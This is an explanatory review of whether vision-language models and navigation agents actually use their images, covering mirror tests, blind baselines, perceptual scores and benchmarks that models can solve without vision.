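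Several real models behaved much like these constant policies. The researchers tested four small models on both the car and the drone, and in five of the eight combinations the model chose the same action at least 98% of the time. SmolVLM varied its actions most on the drone, but the surrounding geometry explained only 8% of that variation.

The same problem appeared in a different simulation, which used a wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera. A vision-language model, Gemma 4, chose a general direction once a second. A conventional control program, which already knew where the obstacles were, followed that direction while avoiding them. The robot reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs with Gemma 4's directions, 14 with random directions and 24 when the direction was always LEFT. When the camera image was mirrored, the robot again reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs with Gemma 4, which still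 never chose RIGHT. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

### Could anything pass the test?

When every model fails, the test may be flawed. The vehicles might be too small to make out, or the program that reads the answers might swap left and right. A null result therefore needs a positive control, which is something that should pass the test and does.

de Curtò and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that measured distances from the pixels alone, without access to the simulator's records. It estimated 274 distances to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 0.090 metres, and in all ten cases where it chose a direction, it chose the opposite one for the mirrored frame. The frames therefore contain the necessary information, and a controller can pass the mirror test.

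Six smaller vision-language models all failed the same test, even though their images were enlarged and included a 10-metre ruler and a legend identifying the controlled car and the lane directions. The best model swapped left and right correctly in only 13.4% of cases. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-9B were fairly good at recognising when a vehicle was close, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on close and distant vehicles) of 86% and 87%, but their distance estimates were wrong by an average of 16.0 and 13.1 metres.

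The positive control was built for this simulator's graphics, so it shows that the information is in the picture, not that a general model should find it easy to extract. Ten directional decisions are also a very small sample. Accurate perception did not make the control a better driver here. It crashed in 2 of 12 drives, while four of the vision-language models each crashed in only one. One of those four, Qwen3.5-9B, chose SLOW for 308 of its 310 decisions.

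The models' judgements of distance were useful when combined. Mirroring a frame does not change how close a vehicle is, so the researchers asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-9B about both versions and counted a frame as hazardous if at least two of the four answers were warnings. On 272 frames that they had not used to choose the models or the rule, balanced accuracy reached 95.4%, compared with about 87% for Gemma 4 alone on the original frames. They devised this method after collecting the models' answers and tested it only on recorded frames.

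### Would the models do better with ordinary pictures?

The failure to swap left and right may depend largely on the overhead view. The car's left is up or down in the picture, so the model has to convert the picture to the driver's viewpoint before it can answer. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes poor use of images for vertical relations, which makes this explanation plausible, although that Qwen model is smaller and was tested on different questions.

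Current models use the image to answer many left–right questions about ordinary pictures. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the horizontal position a model records for each image patch, so that a patch on the far left had the position of one on the far right. They left the pixels unchanged. Three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then gave the same answer as they did to a mirrored image on 84% to 93% of questions.

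Those questions offered only two answers, so anything that confused the model could also produce the opposite one. Cui and colleagues checked this by rearranging the positions at random. Many answers changed, but the share that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the rearrangement reversed the order of the two objects than when it kept it. So the models were using the objects' order, though some of the apparent success came from disruption. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also tended to default to "left".

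The failed mirror test is therefore evidence about choosing a driving direction from an overhead diagram, not about telling left from right in general. The wheeled robot is a partial exception, because Gemma 4 ignored the mirroring even though the robot's camera faced forwards, but this was an exploratory test of one model.

### The prompt changes the result

A model's apparent use of images can also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose its most common action in 37% of its answers. When de Curtò and colleagues warned it that earlier controllers had failed by repeating the same action, and told it that different images must lead to different actions, the share of its most common action rose to 93%. Giving it a few example answers raised the share to 96%.

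Some other prompts made models' answers more varied. Asking MiniCPM-V-4.5 to reason step by step reduced its most common action from 98% to 49% of answers. For SmolVLM, a very short prompt reduced this share from 89% to 48%, but giving it examples raised the share to 100%.

More varied answers don't show that a model is using the image better, because random answers vary too. A higher IDI doesn't show this either. Adding examples raised Qwen's IDI from 0.63 to 1.00 but made its answers to real frames almost constant, which made it more like MiniCPM. The researchers did not report mutual information for the different prompts, which would have shown whether any of them helped the models respond to the traffic.

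A repeat of the full test of the hosted models thirty minutes later gave the same five verdicts. This makes a temporary fault in the service a less likely explanation, but the repeat used the same frames and prompt, and a model that fails with one prompt may do better with another.

### Running the battery on a trained navigation agent

A trained VLN agent doesn't need a prompt to explain its task, but it has a memory, an instruction and often several sensors. To apply the same tests to it, an experimenter could replay a recorded route up to a decision, change the view there, and compare the agent's next move with the one it makes when the view is unchanged.

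Tests that alter an agent's stored images need the same care as tests that alter its current view. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the free-movement version of Room-to-Room. The agent keeps eight earlier frames. When it kept only four after training, its success rate in familiar buildings fell from 62.7% to 18.0%, and when it kept none, it never stopped. It had always trained with eight, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar number of frames. Replacing old frames with other real images would keep the number the same.

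The noise floor may be small for a trained agent that always picks its most probable action. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested three models, including Uni-NaVid, that follow a person through simulated buildings. Repeating the normal test runs changed their success rates by less than one percentage point. An agent that samples actions from its probabilities would need more repeats.

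When an agent outputs a path instead of choosing from a list, the experimenter has to measure how far a perturbation moves the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for driving models that write an explanation before they steer. For each model, they compared the shift with the one caused by blanking the cameras. Rewriting one model's explanation to state a different decision moved its path about 19% as far as blanking its cameras did, after they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

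A VLN test should also score the agent's movement, not its description of that movement. The same driving model, Alpamayo-1.5, moved to the side it had named in only 71 of 155 cases. Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had cited as reasons for an action. The new explanations no longer mentioned the objects, but the new path didn't always match the explanation.

Tests of a VLN agent need a positive control that works from images. Karim and colleagues' movement program succeeded in 99.7% of episodes when they supplied the correct directions and stopping point. This rules out a fault in how the agent moves, but the camera images could still lack information the agent needs. The non-visual baselines should include typical routes as well as constant actions, since agents in Room-to-Room can gain a lot from habits such as stopping after about five moves.

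### Why mirroring must change the words too

If the instruction is "turn left at the sofa" and the experimenter mirrors only the view, the sofa appears on the right but the instruction still contains "left", so no action is clearly correct. Swapping "left" and "right" in the instruction makes turning right the correct action. Other directional inputs, such as depth images, headings and earlier moves, also need to be mirrored. Zhu and colleagues changed only the images in their mirror test.

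Training methods already use this rule. Point-goal navigation has no instructions to change, so *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) pairs mirrored frames with the opposite turn. It notes that mirrored homes are quite realistic because architects often prepare mirror-image floor plans.

In the instructions, Karim and colleagues swap "left" and "right" only where they give a direction. They leave compass words unchanged, as well as the "right" in phrases like "stop right before the door". Applying the swap twice should restore the original text, and it did so exactly for all but one of the 57,513 training instructions. In the exception, a misspelt "leFt" became "left".

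However, an agent can pass this full mirror test without using the image. If it just follows the word "left", it will follow the word "right" after the swap. Suppose a corridor has an opening on each side, with a sofa by the left one, and the instruction is "take the left opening, by the sofa".

| View | Instruction | An agent that follows only the direction word | An agent that looks only for the sofa |
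|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Left | Left |
| Mirrored | "Left" becomes "right" | Right | Right |
| Mirrored | Normal | Left | Right |
| Normal | "Left" becomes "right" | Right | Left |
| Mirrored | "Take the opening by the sofa" | No guidance | Right |

*Expected choices of two hypothetical agents.*

Researchers can test whether an agent behaves consistently by changing both the view and the text. If they change only one, they can see which one the agent follows, although neither choice is wrong when the two conflict.

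Karim and colleagues changed only the words in the first part of 389 instructions. For an early version of their agent, the first turn reversed in 44% of cases and success fell by 8.5 percentage points. For a version with extra training on routes that began behind it, the first turn reversed in 21% of cases and success fell by 4.1 points. The words clearly mattered, but most first turns did not follow the new wording. The agents may have turned towards something they recognised, or may have had a habit of turning one way.

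The last row of the table is a cleaner test of grounding, because the view alone determines the correct side. About 12% of the instructions that Karim and colleagues used for training contain no directional "left" or "right", and some of these probably name a landmark suitable for this test.

The experimenter would still need to confirm that the agent was using the sofa, and Zlotnikov and colleagues show why this is difficult. They mirrored a sudden rotation of the robot while keeping every earlier frame identical. In two of their models, a simple classifier could read the direction of rotation from the internal state just before the decision. But when they replaced only the part of the state that the classifier used, substituting its mirrored version, the turn changed by just a few per cent as much as it did with the full mirrored image. They compared this result with random changes of the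 same size and, as a positive control, with replacing the whole state. A model can therefore contain the right information about an image while something else largely determines which way it turns.

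## What does a navigation score measure if it survives the loss of images?

A success rate combines many decisions, so it reveals little about what guided the agent. When the score stays the same without images, people often confuse four explanations:

- The benchmark can be solved without vision. The other inputs are enough to reach this score.
- The agent ignores vision. It would make the same moves whatever its camera showed.
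- The agent uses vision but generalises badly. It learned what its training buildings look like, and this doesn't help it in new ones.
- The agent gets the same information through another channel. It uses images when it has them, and headings, a map or the text when it doesn't.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Saying that a task can be solved without images also has to mean that it can be solved as well as the tested agent solves it. On Room-to-Room (R2R), blind agents matched some early sighted agents in new buildings, but none came close to the 72% that DUET later reached with images.

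### Which results support which explanation

Three tests help separate the explanations: retraining the agent without images, removing the images from the trained agent, and changing what the image shows so that a different action becomes correct.

| Retrained blind agent | Trained agent, images removed | Trained agent, content changed | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the sighted agent | No drop | Same action | The benchmark can be solved without vision, and the agent probably ignores the content that changed |
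| As good as the sighted agent | No drop | New correct action | The benchmark can be solved without vision, and the agent uses vision but can get the same information elsewhere |
| As good in new buildings, worse in training buildings | Drop, mostly in training buildings | New correct action, mostly in training buildings | The agent uses vision but generalises badly |
| As good as the sighted agent | Drop | Same action | The benchmark can be solved without vision; the agent may use other parts of the image, or the missing images may have confused it |
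| Much worse | Drop | New correct action | The agent needs vision and acts on the content that changed |
| Much worse | Drop | Same action | The agent needs vision for something else, such as avoiding walls |
| Much worse | No drop | Either | Something is probably wrong with the experiment, such as too little blind training |

"Images removed" here means a neutral replacement that the agent can cope with, not a misleading one such as a photograph of another room.

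None of the navigation studies described so far ran all three tests on the same agent. The early R2R agents best fit the third row, because images helped them much more in training buildings than in new ones. However, this judgement is based only on retraining.

### Two cases where removing one input misleads

Suppose a corridor ends at a junction, where left and right are equally often correct.

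In the redundant case, the image shows a sign pointing towards the goal, and the list of permitted moves contains only the correct turn, so either input is enough. In the joint case, the instruction names a red door or a blue door, and the two doors swap sides at random. The agent needs the instruction to know which door to look for and the image to know where that door is.

| What the agent receives | Redundant case | Joint case |
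|---|---|---|
| Image and the other input | 100% | 100% |
| Image only | 100% | 50% |
| Other input only | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

*Best possible success at the junction. The other input is the list of moves in the redundant case and the instruction in the joint case.*

In the redundant case, removing both inputs lowers the score by 50 points, but removing either one alone does not lower it. A researcher who removes only one input at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

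In the joint case, the agent scores at chance with either input alone, so a researcher who tests each one that way may conclude that both are useless. Removing either input from the full agent lowers its score by 50 points. The two losses add up to 100 points, although the full agent scored only 50 points above chance, so we can't treat each loss as that input's share of the score.

Information theory describes the difference more exactly. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses a method called partial information decomposition, which splits what an image V and a text L together reveal about an answer Y into four parts:

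I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is the information that both the image and the text contain, U_V is the information only in the image, U_L is the information only in the text, and S is the information available only when the two are combined. The redundant junction has R = 1 bit and the joint junction has S = 1 bit. In each case, the other three parts are zero.

An image on its own provides R + U_V. Removing the image but keeping the text takes away U_V + S. As Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, the loss from removing images therefore doesn't separate information that only the image contains from information that needs both inputs. The four parts are also harder to measure than a success rate. For example, the definition in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition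 Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) requires optimising over many possible probability distributions.

A simpler calculation needs only the four scores in the table. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, define the cooperation between two inputs as:

C = score(both) − score(image only) − score(other only) + score(neither)

The cooperation score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 in the redundant case and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 in the joint case. *SHAPE* also scores how much each input contributes on its own. The image's contribution is 0.25 in both cases, so only the cooperation score differs between them.

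Thomason and colleagues report all four scores for their retrained agents. In the unseen kitchens of THOR-Nav, where the agent must approach a named object, the full agent succeeded in 18.1% of episodes. The agent with images but no text succeeded in 7.5%, the one with text but no images in 3.5%, and the one with neither in 2.9%. Cooperation is therefore 10 percentage points, as we would expect if the agent must match a word to what it sees.

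On R2R with teacher forcing, the same calculation gives −2.0 points, which is small enough to be sampling error. There is no sign that the original R2R agent gained anything from combining words with images in new buildings. (*SHAPE* uses one trained model with inputs set to zero. With retrained agents, the result says more about the task than about any one agent.)

### The gain over the best blind agent

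To find out how much images add to a published score, we can subtract the highest score that any agent reached without them:

gain = score(sighted agent) − score(best blind agent)

The blind agents must have the same other inputs and face the same episodes, but they can use any training method or none.

The original R2R agent, trained with student forcing, succeeded in 21.8% of episodes in new buildings. Retrained without images, it scored 13.9%, which suggests that vision adds 7.9 points. The hand-written program that picks a random direction and walks forward also uses no images, and it scored 16.3%, which reduces the gain to 5.5 points. Compared with the blind agent trained with teacher forcing, which scored 22.1%, the gain is −0.3 points. In training buildings, the best sighted agent scored 38.6% and the best blind one 23.0%, a gain of 15.6 points.

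A gain of about zero means that the sighted agent did about as well as a blind agent could. The gain doesn't measure how much the sighted agent used its images. In the redundant junction, an agent that steers entirely by the sign has a gain of zero, because a blind agent can do equally well from the list of moves. A large gain doesn't show that an agent understands its instruction, since the images may only have kept it from bumping into furniture.

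The gain also depends on how much effort went into building the blind agent. For example, a gain calculated from the blind point-goal agent in *Habitat* would have been far too high, because later blind agents did much better.

### Measuring how much a model relies on its images

A different kind of measure looks at one trained model. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle the images among the test questions and measure how far accuracy falls:

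perceptual score = (accuracy − accuracy with shuffled images) / Z

They suggest setting Z to either the model's own accuracy or the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer, which is 1 minus that strategy's accuracy.

This measure can distinguish between agents that have the same gain over a blind agent. At the redundant junction, an agent that follows the permitted moves and one that follows the sign both have a gain of zero. When their images are shuffled, the first performs equally well, while the second drops to 50%. The second agent's unnormalised score is only 0.5, even though it relies on the sign completely, because half of the shuffled signs still point the right way. *SHAPE* therefore recommends scoring replacement inputs from examples with the same answer separately from those with a different answer.

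The choice of Z can also change the ranking, as it did for four models on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs.

| Model | Accuracy | With shuffled images | Score, divided by room for improvement | Score, divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 69.0 | 36.5 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| BAN | 65.7 | 35.1 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| BUTD | 63.1 | 34.4 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| LMH | 54.3 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 48.6 |

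*In per cent, from Gat and colleagues.*

LMH relies on images least by one calculation and most by the other. LXMERT is the most accurate model and loses the most when its images are shuffled, so these results don't support Gat and colleagues' claim that newer, more accurate models tend to use images less than their predecessors.

The evidence is better on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA benchmark in which the common answers differ between training and testing. The most accurate model there, CSS, answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the correct images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. Its developers added training examples with altered images or questions to improve its reasoning, but these examples also changed how often "yes" and "no" were correct in training.

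Gat and colleagues tested whether that was enough to explain the improvement by giving an older model the new mix of answers without altering any image or question. Its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS's 57.9%.

Newer work measures reliance on images and text separately for each question. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collect models' answers with the image, the text, both or neither. They combine these with an estimate of how much of the answer each input contains, then sort questions by whether they depend mainly on the image, mainly on the text, on either one, or on both together.

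The estimate matters because models may not use the information a question contains. A picture may show the colour of a pavement, for example, while every model can answer "grey" without it. Navigation researchers could sort individual decisions in the same way to show how many in a benchmark require the agent to look.

### High scores without any image

The problem also affects current benchmarks for general vision-language models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. They removed the images and videos without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

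This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical images. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the image, and 50% by guessing without it, would keep 71% of its accuracy.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing scores 25%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share kept to 45%. This is still a lot, especially because MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could answer.

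Asadi and colleagues also claim that every model they tested scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images. The model was right 32.1% of the time without images and 68.8% with them, so images added 36.7 points.

They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the question-only model for embodied question answering, it learned which answers were likely by training on the benchmark's own questions. The result shows that ReXVQA can be solved without vision, but it doesn't show whether the leading models ignore the X-rays.

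A model's score without images also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without this warning in 23 subjects and lower in five. Many benchmark designers use such a prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some of these questions.

Without the warning, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, on average, when asked 200 questions about absent images. This is a serious fault in a medical system, where an upload can fail. But it doesn't show that a model invents details when it has the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can observe this directly from the answer, so it compares answers with and without the image instead.

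Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained in each of three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them.

B-Clean also removes many good questions. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³), so the filter would discard more than half of a perfect benchmark. In practice, it removed 75% of MMMU-Pro.

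The filter also distorts the remaining scores. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly without the image, so any tendency to repeat that answer lowers its score. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

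### Images that change without changing the answer

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, altered images instead of removing them. He had a program find the part of the image that the question is about, such as a spoon, and blurred only that part. He then measured how much the probabilities of the model's next word changed:

VSI = KL(P(word | image) ‖ P(word | blurred image))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 when they are identical. Zhang counted a model as insensitive to a question when this index was below 0.05. Across six models and three benchmarks, the share of questions to which a model was insensitive ranged from 40% to 97%.

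In a test on 200 questions, one model did respond to its images, though not always to the part that seemed to matter. When he blurred the relevant region, 41.5% of the questions remained below the threshold, compared with only 6% when he blurred the whole image.

Some of that insensitivity may be reasonable. If the question is whether a picture contains a spoon and it doesn't, blurring a spot the program mistook for a spoon shouldn't change the answer. If there is a spoon, a table laid for soup may make it easy to guess even when it is blurred. The program also has trouble with charts and diagrams, which make up much of the benchmark with the highest share of insensitive cases.

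Zhang argues that the models register the blur but don't use it. On 83 questions to which one of the models was insensitive, a simple classifier could tell blurred images from clean ones using each model's vision network, with an accuracy of 72% to 79%. Blurring changed the model's most likely next word in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of at least 65 points. However, the classifier would be right half the time by guessing, and a model that detects blur shouldn't change a correct answer because of it. The gap shows that some information about the blur reached the vision network, but it doesn't show that the model discarded information it needed.

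Different models tended to be insensitive to the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This suggests that the insensitivity comes partly from the questions.

A low index doesn't reliably mean a wrong answer, though. On one benchmark, the model Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of 10.5% on the questions where it was least sensitive and 0% on those where it was most sensitive. On another, the rates were 15% and 25%, respectively.

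Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* that many answers stayed the same as they blurred images more and more strongly, and that these answers still earned credit on the twelve benchmarks they tested. This is compatible with Zhang's result for whole images, because a model's probabilities can change a good deal without changing which answer is most probable.

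### If the agent arrives, does it matter how?

A good defence of benchmarks that an agent can solve without looking is that the task is to reach the goal, however the agent does it. People take shortcuts too, as when they walk to the bathroom in the dark.

Having the same information from two sources can even be an advantage, since a robot could then finish its route with a dirty lens. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) tries to increase the overlap between what a model gets from images and from text, so that it keeps working when one of them is unclear or damaged.

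This defence works when the robot will always have the same inputs as in the benchmark. A warehouse robot with an accurate map and a reliable position sensor may not need to recognise much.

But an agent that relies on a shortcut may score lower when the shortcut is removed. Blind outdoor agents completed far fewer routes when they weren't given the junction type, and Krantz and colleagues' blind agent never succeeded without a navigation graph.

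The comparison with people is incomplete, because someone who finds their own bathroom in the dark can still turn on the light in a hotel. An agent that uses vision alongside a second source of information can likewise fall back on vision, but an agent that never learned to use its camera can't. Both may have the same success rate on the benchmark, so a buyer can't use that rate to predict which one will cope in a new place.

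Whether the shortcut matters depends on what the success rate is used to claim. The rate is good evidence that an agent can complete similar routes with the same inputs, but poor evidence that it can connect words to what it sees, which many of these benchmarks are supposed to measure.

### What a benchmark report should include

Readers need the following to interpret a navigation score:

- Every input the agent receives, including permitted moves, headings and the order in which candidate views appear.
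- The score of a blind agent with all the other inputs, trained and tuned as carefully as the sighted one.
- The score of an agent with images but no instruction. Thomason and colleagues recommend removing both inputs in turn, because many papers remove only one.
- The scores of simple programs, such as a random walk or one that always chooses the same action.
- The trained agent's response to missing images and to changed content.
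- Scores in training buildings and in new ones, with error bars and repeated training runs.
- The result of every episode for every agent.

Readers can use the results for individual episodes to check whether blind and sighted agents succeed on the same ones. *Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison possible by recording each answer and navigation attempt along with the sensors the agent had at the time.

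*Lost on Campus* reports uncertainty and simple baselines well. In 1,500 episodes, Qwen3.5-27B came within 2.5 metres of the goal 9.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 11.5%) and within 5 metres 34.1% of the time (31.7% to 36.5%). The success rate more than triples when the threshold doubles, so readers need to know which threshold a paper used. The baselines include a program that moves at random, one that moves forward half the time, and one that chooses the action whose view looks most like the goal.

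### Designs that remove shortcuts

The most direct way to make vision necessary is to test agents on pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair have the same instruction, permitted moves and headings, but the landmark is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both.

A blind agent receives identical inputs in the two scenes, but the correct actions differ. If it always picks its most probable action, it can't get both right. If it picks left with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If each scene were scored separately, the same agent would average 50%. Designers can build such pairs fairly easily in a simulated home, where they can move the sofa, but not from photographs of real buildings.

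The randomised kitchens of IQUAD V1 work on a similar principle. Letting agents move freely instead of along a graph removes another source of information, and so does withholding the position sensor.

*Embodied4C* asks open-ended questions and has another language model judge the written answers. This prevents an agent from exploiting a list of options, but the agent can still guess answers such as "grey". The navigation tasks also give up to half marks for getting closer to the target without completing the task, so an agent might score points just by moving in a usual direction. Testing a blind agent on the same tasks would show how many points can be scored without images.

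Asadi and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private or replacing them regularly, because models may otherwise train on them. For navigation, this would mean using new buildings and routes. New buildings and routes don't stop agents from relying on habits that work in any building, such as stopping after about five moves, unless the designers also make the routes more varied.

*SHAPE* reports that models learned to combine their inputs when a task required both, but often relied on one when the other was only helpful. Fang and colleagues tested three models on questions about music videos that were supposed to require both sound and picture, and the models still relied mostly on one, more often the picture. Designers therefore need to train agents on the finished benchmark with each input removed in turn, and change the tasks if those agents do well.
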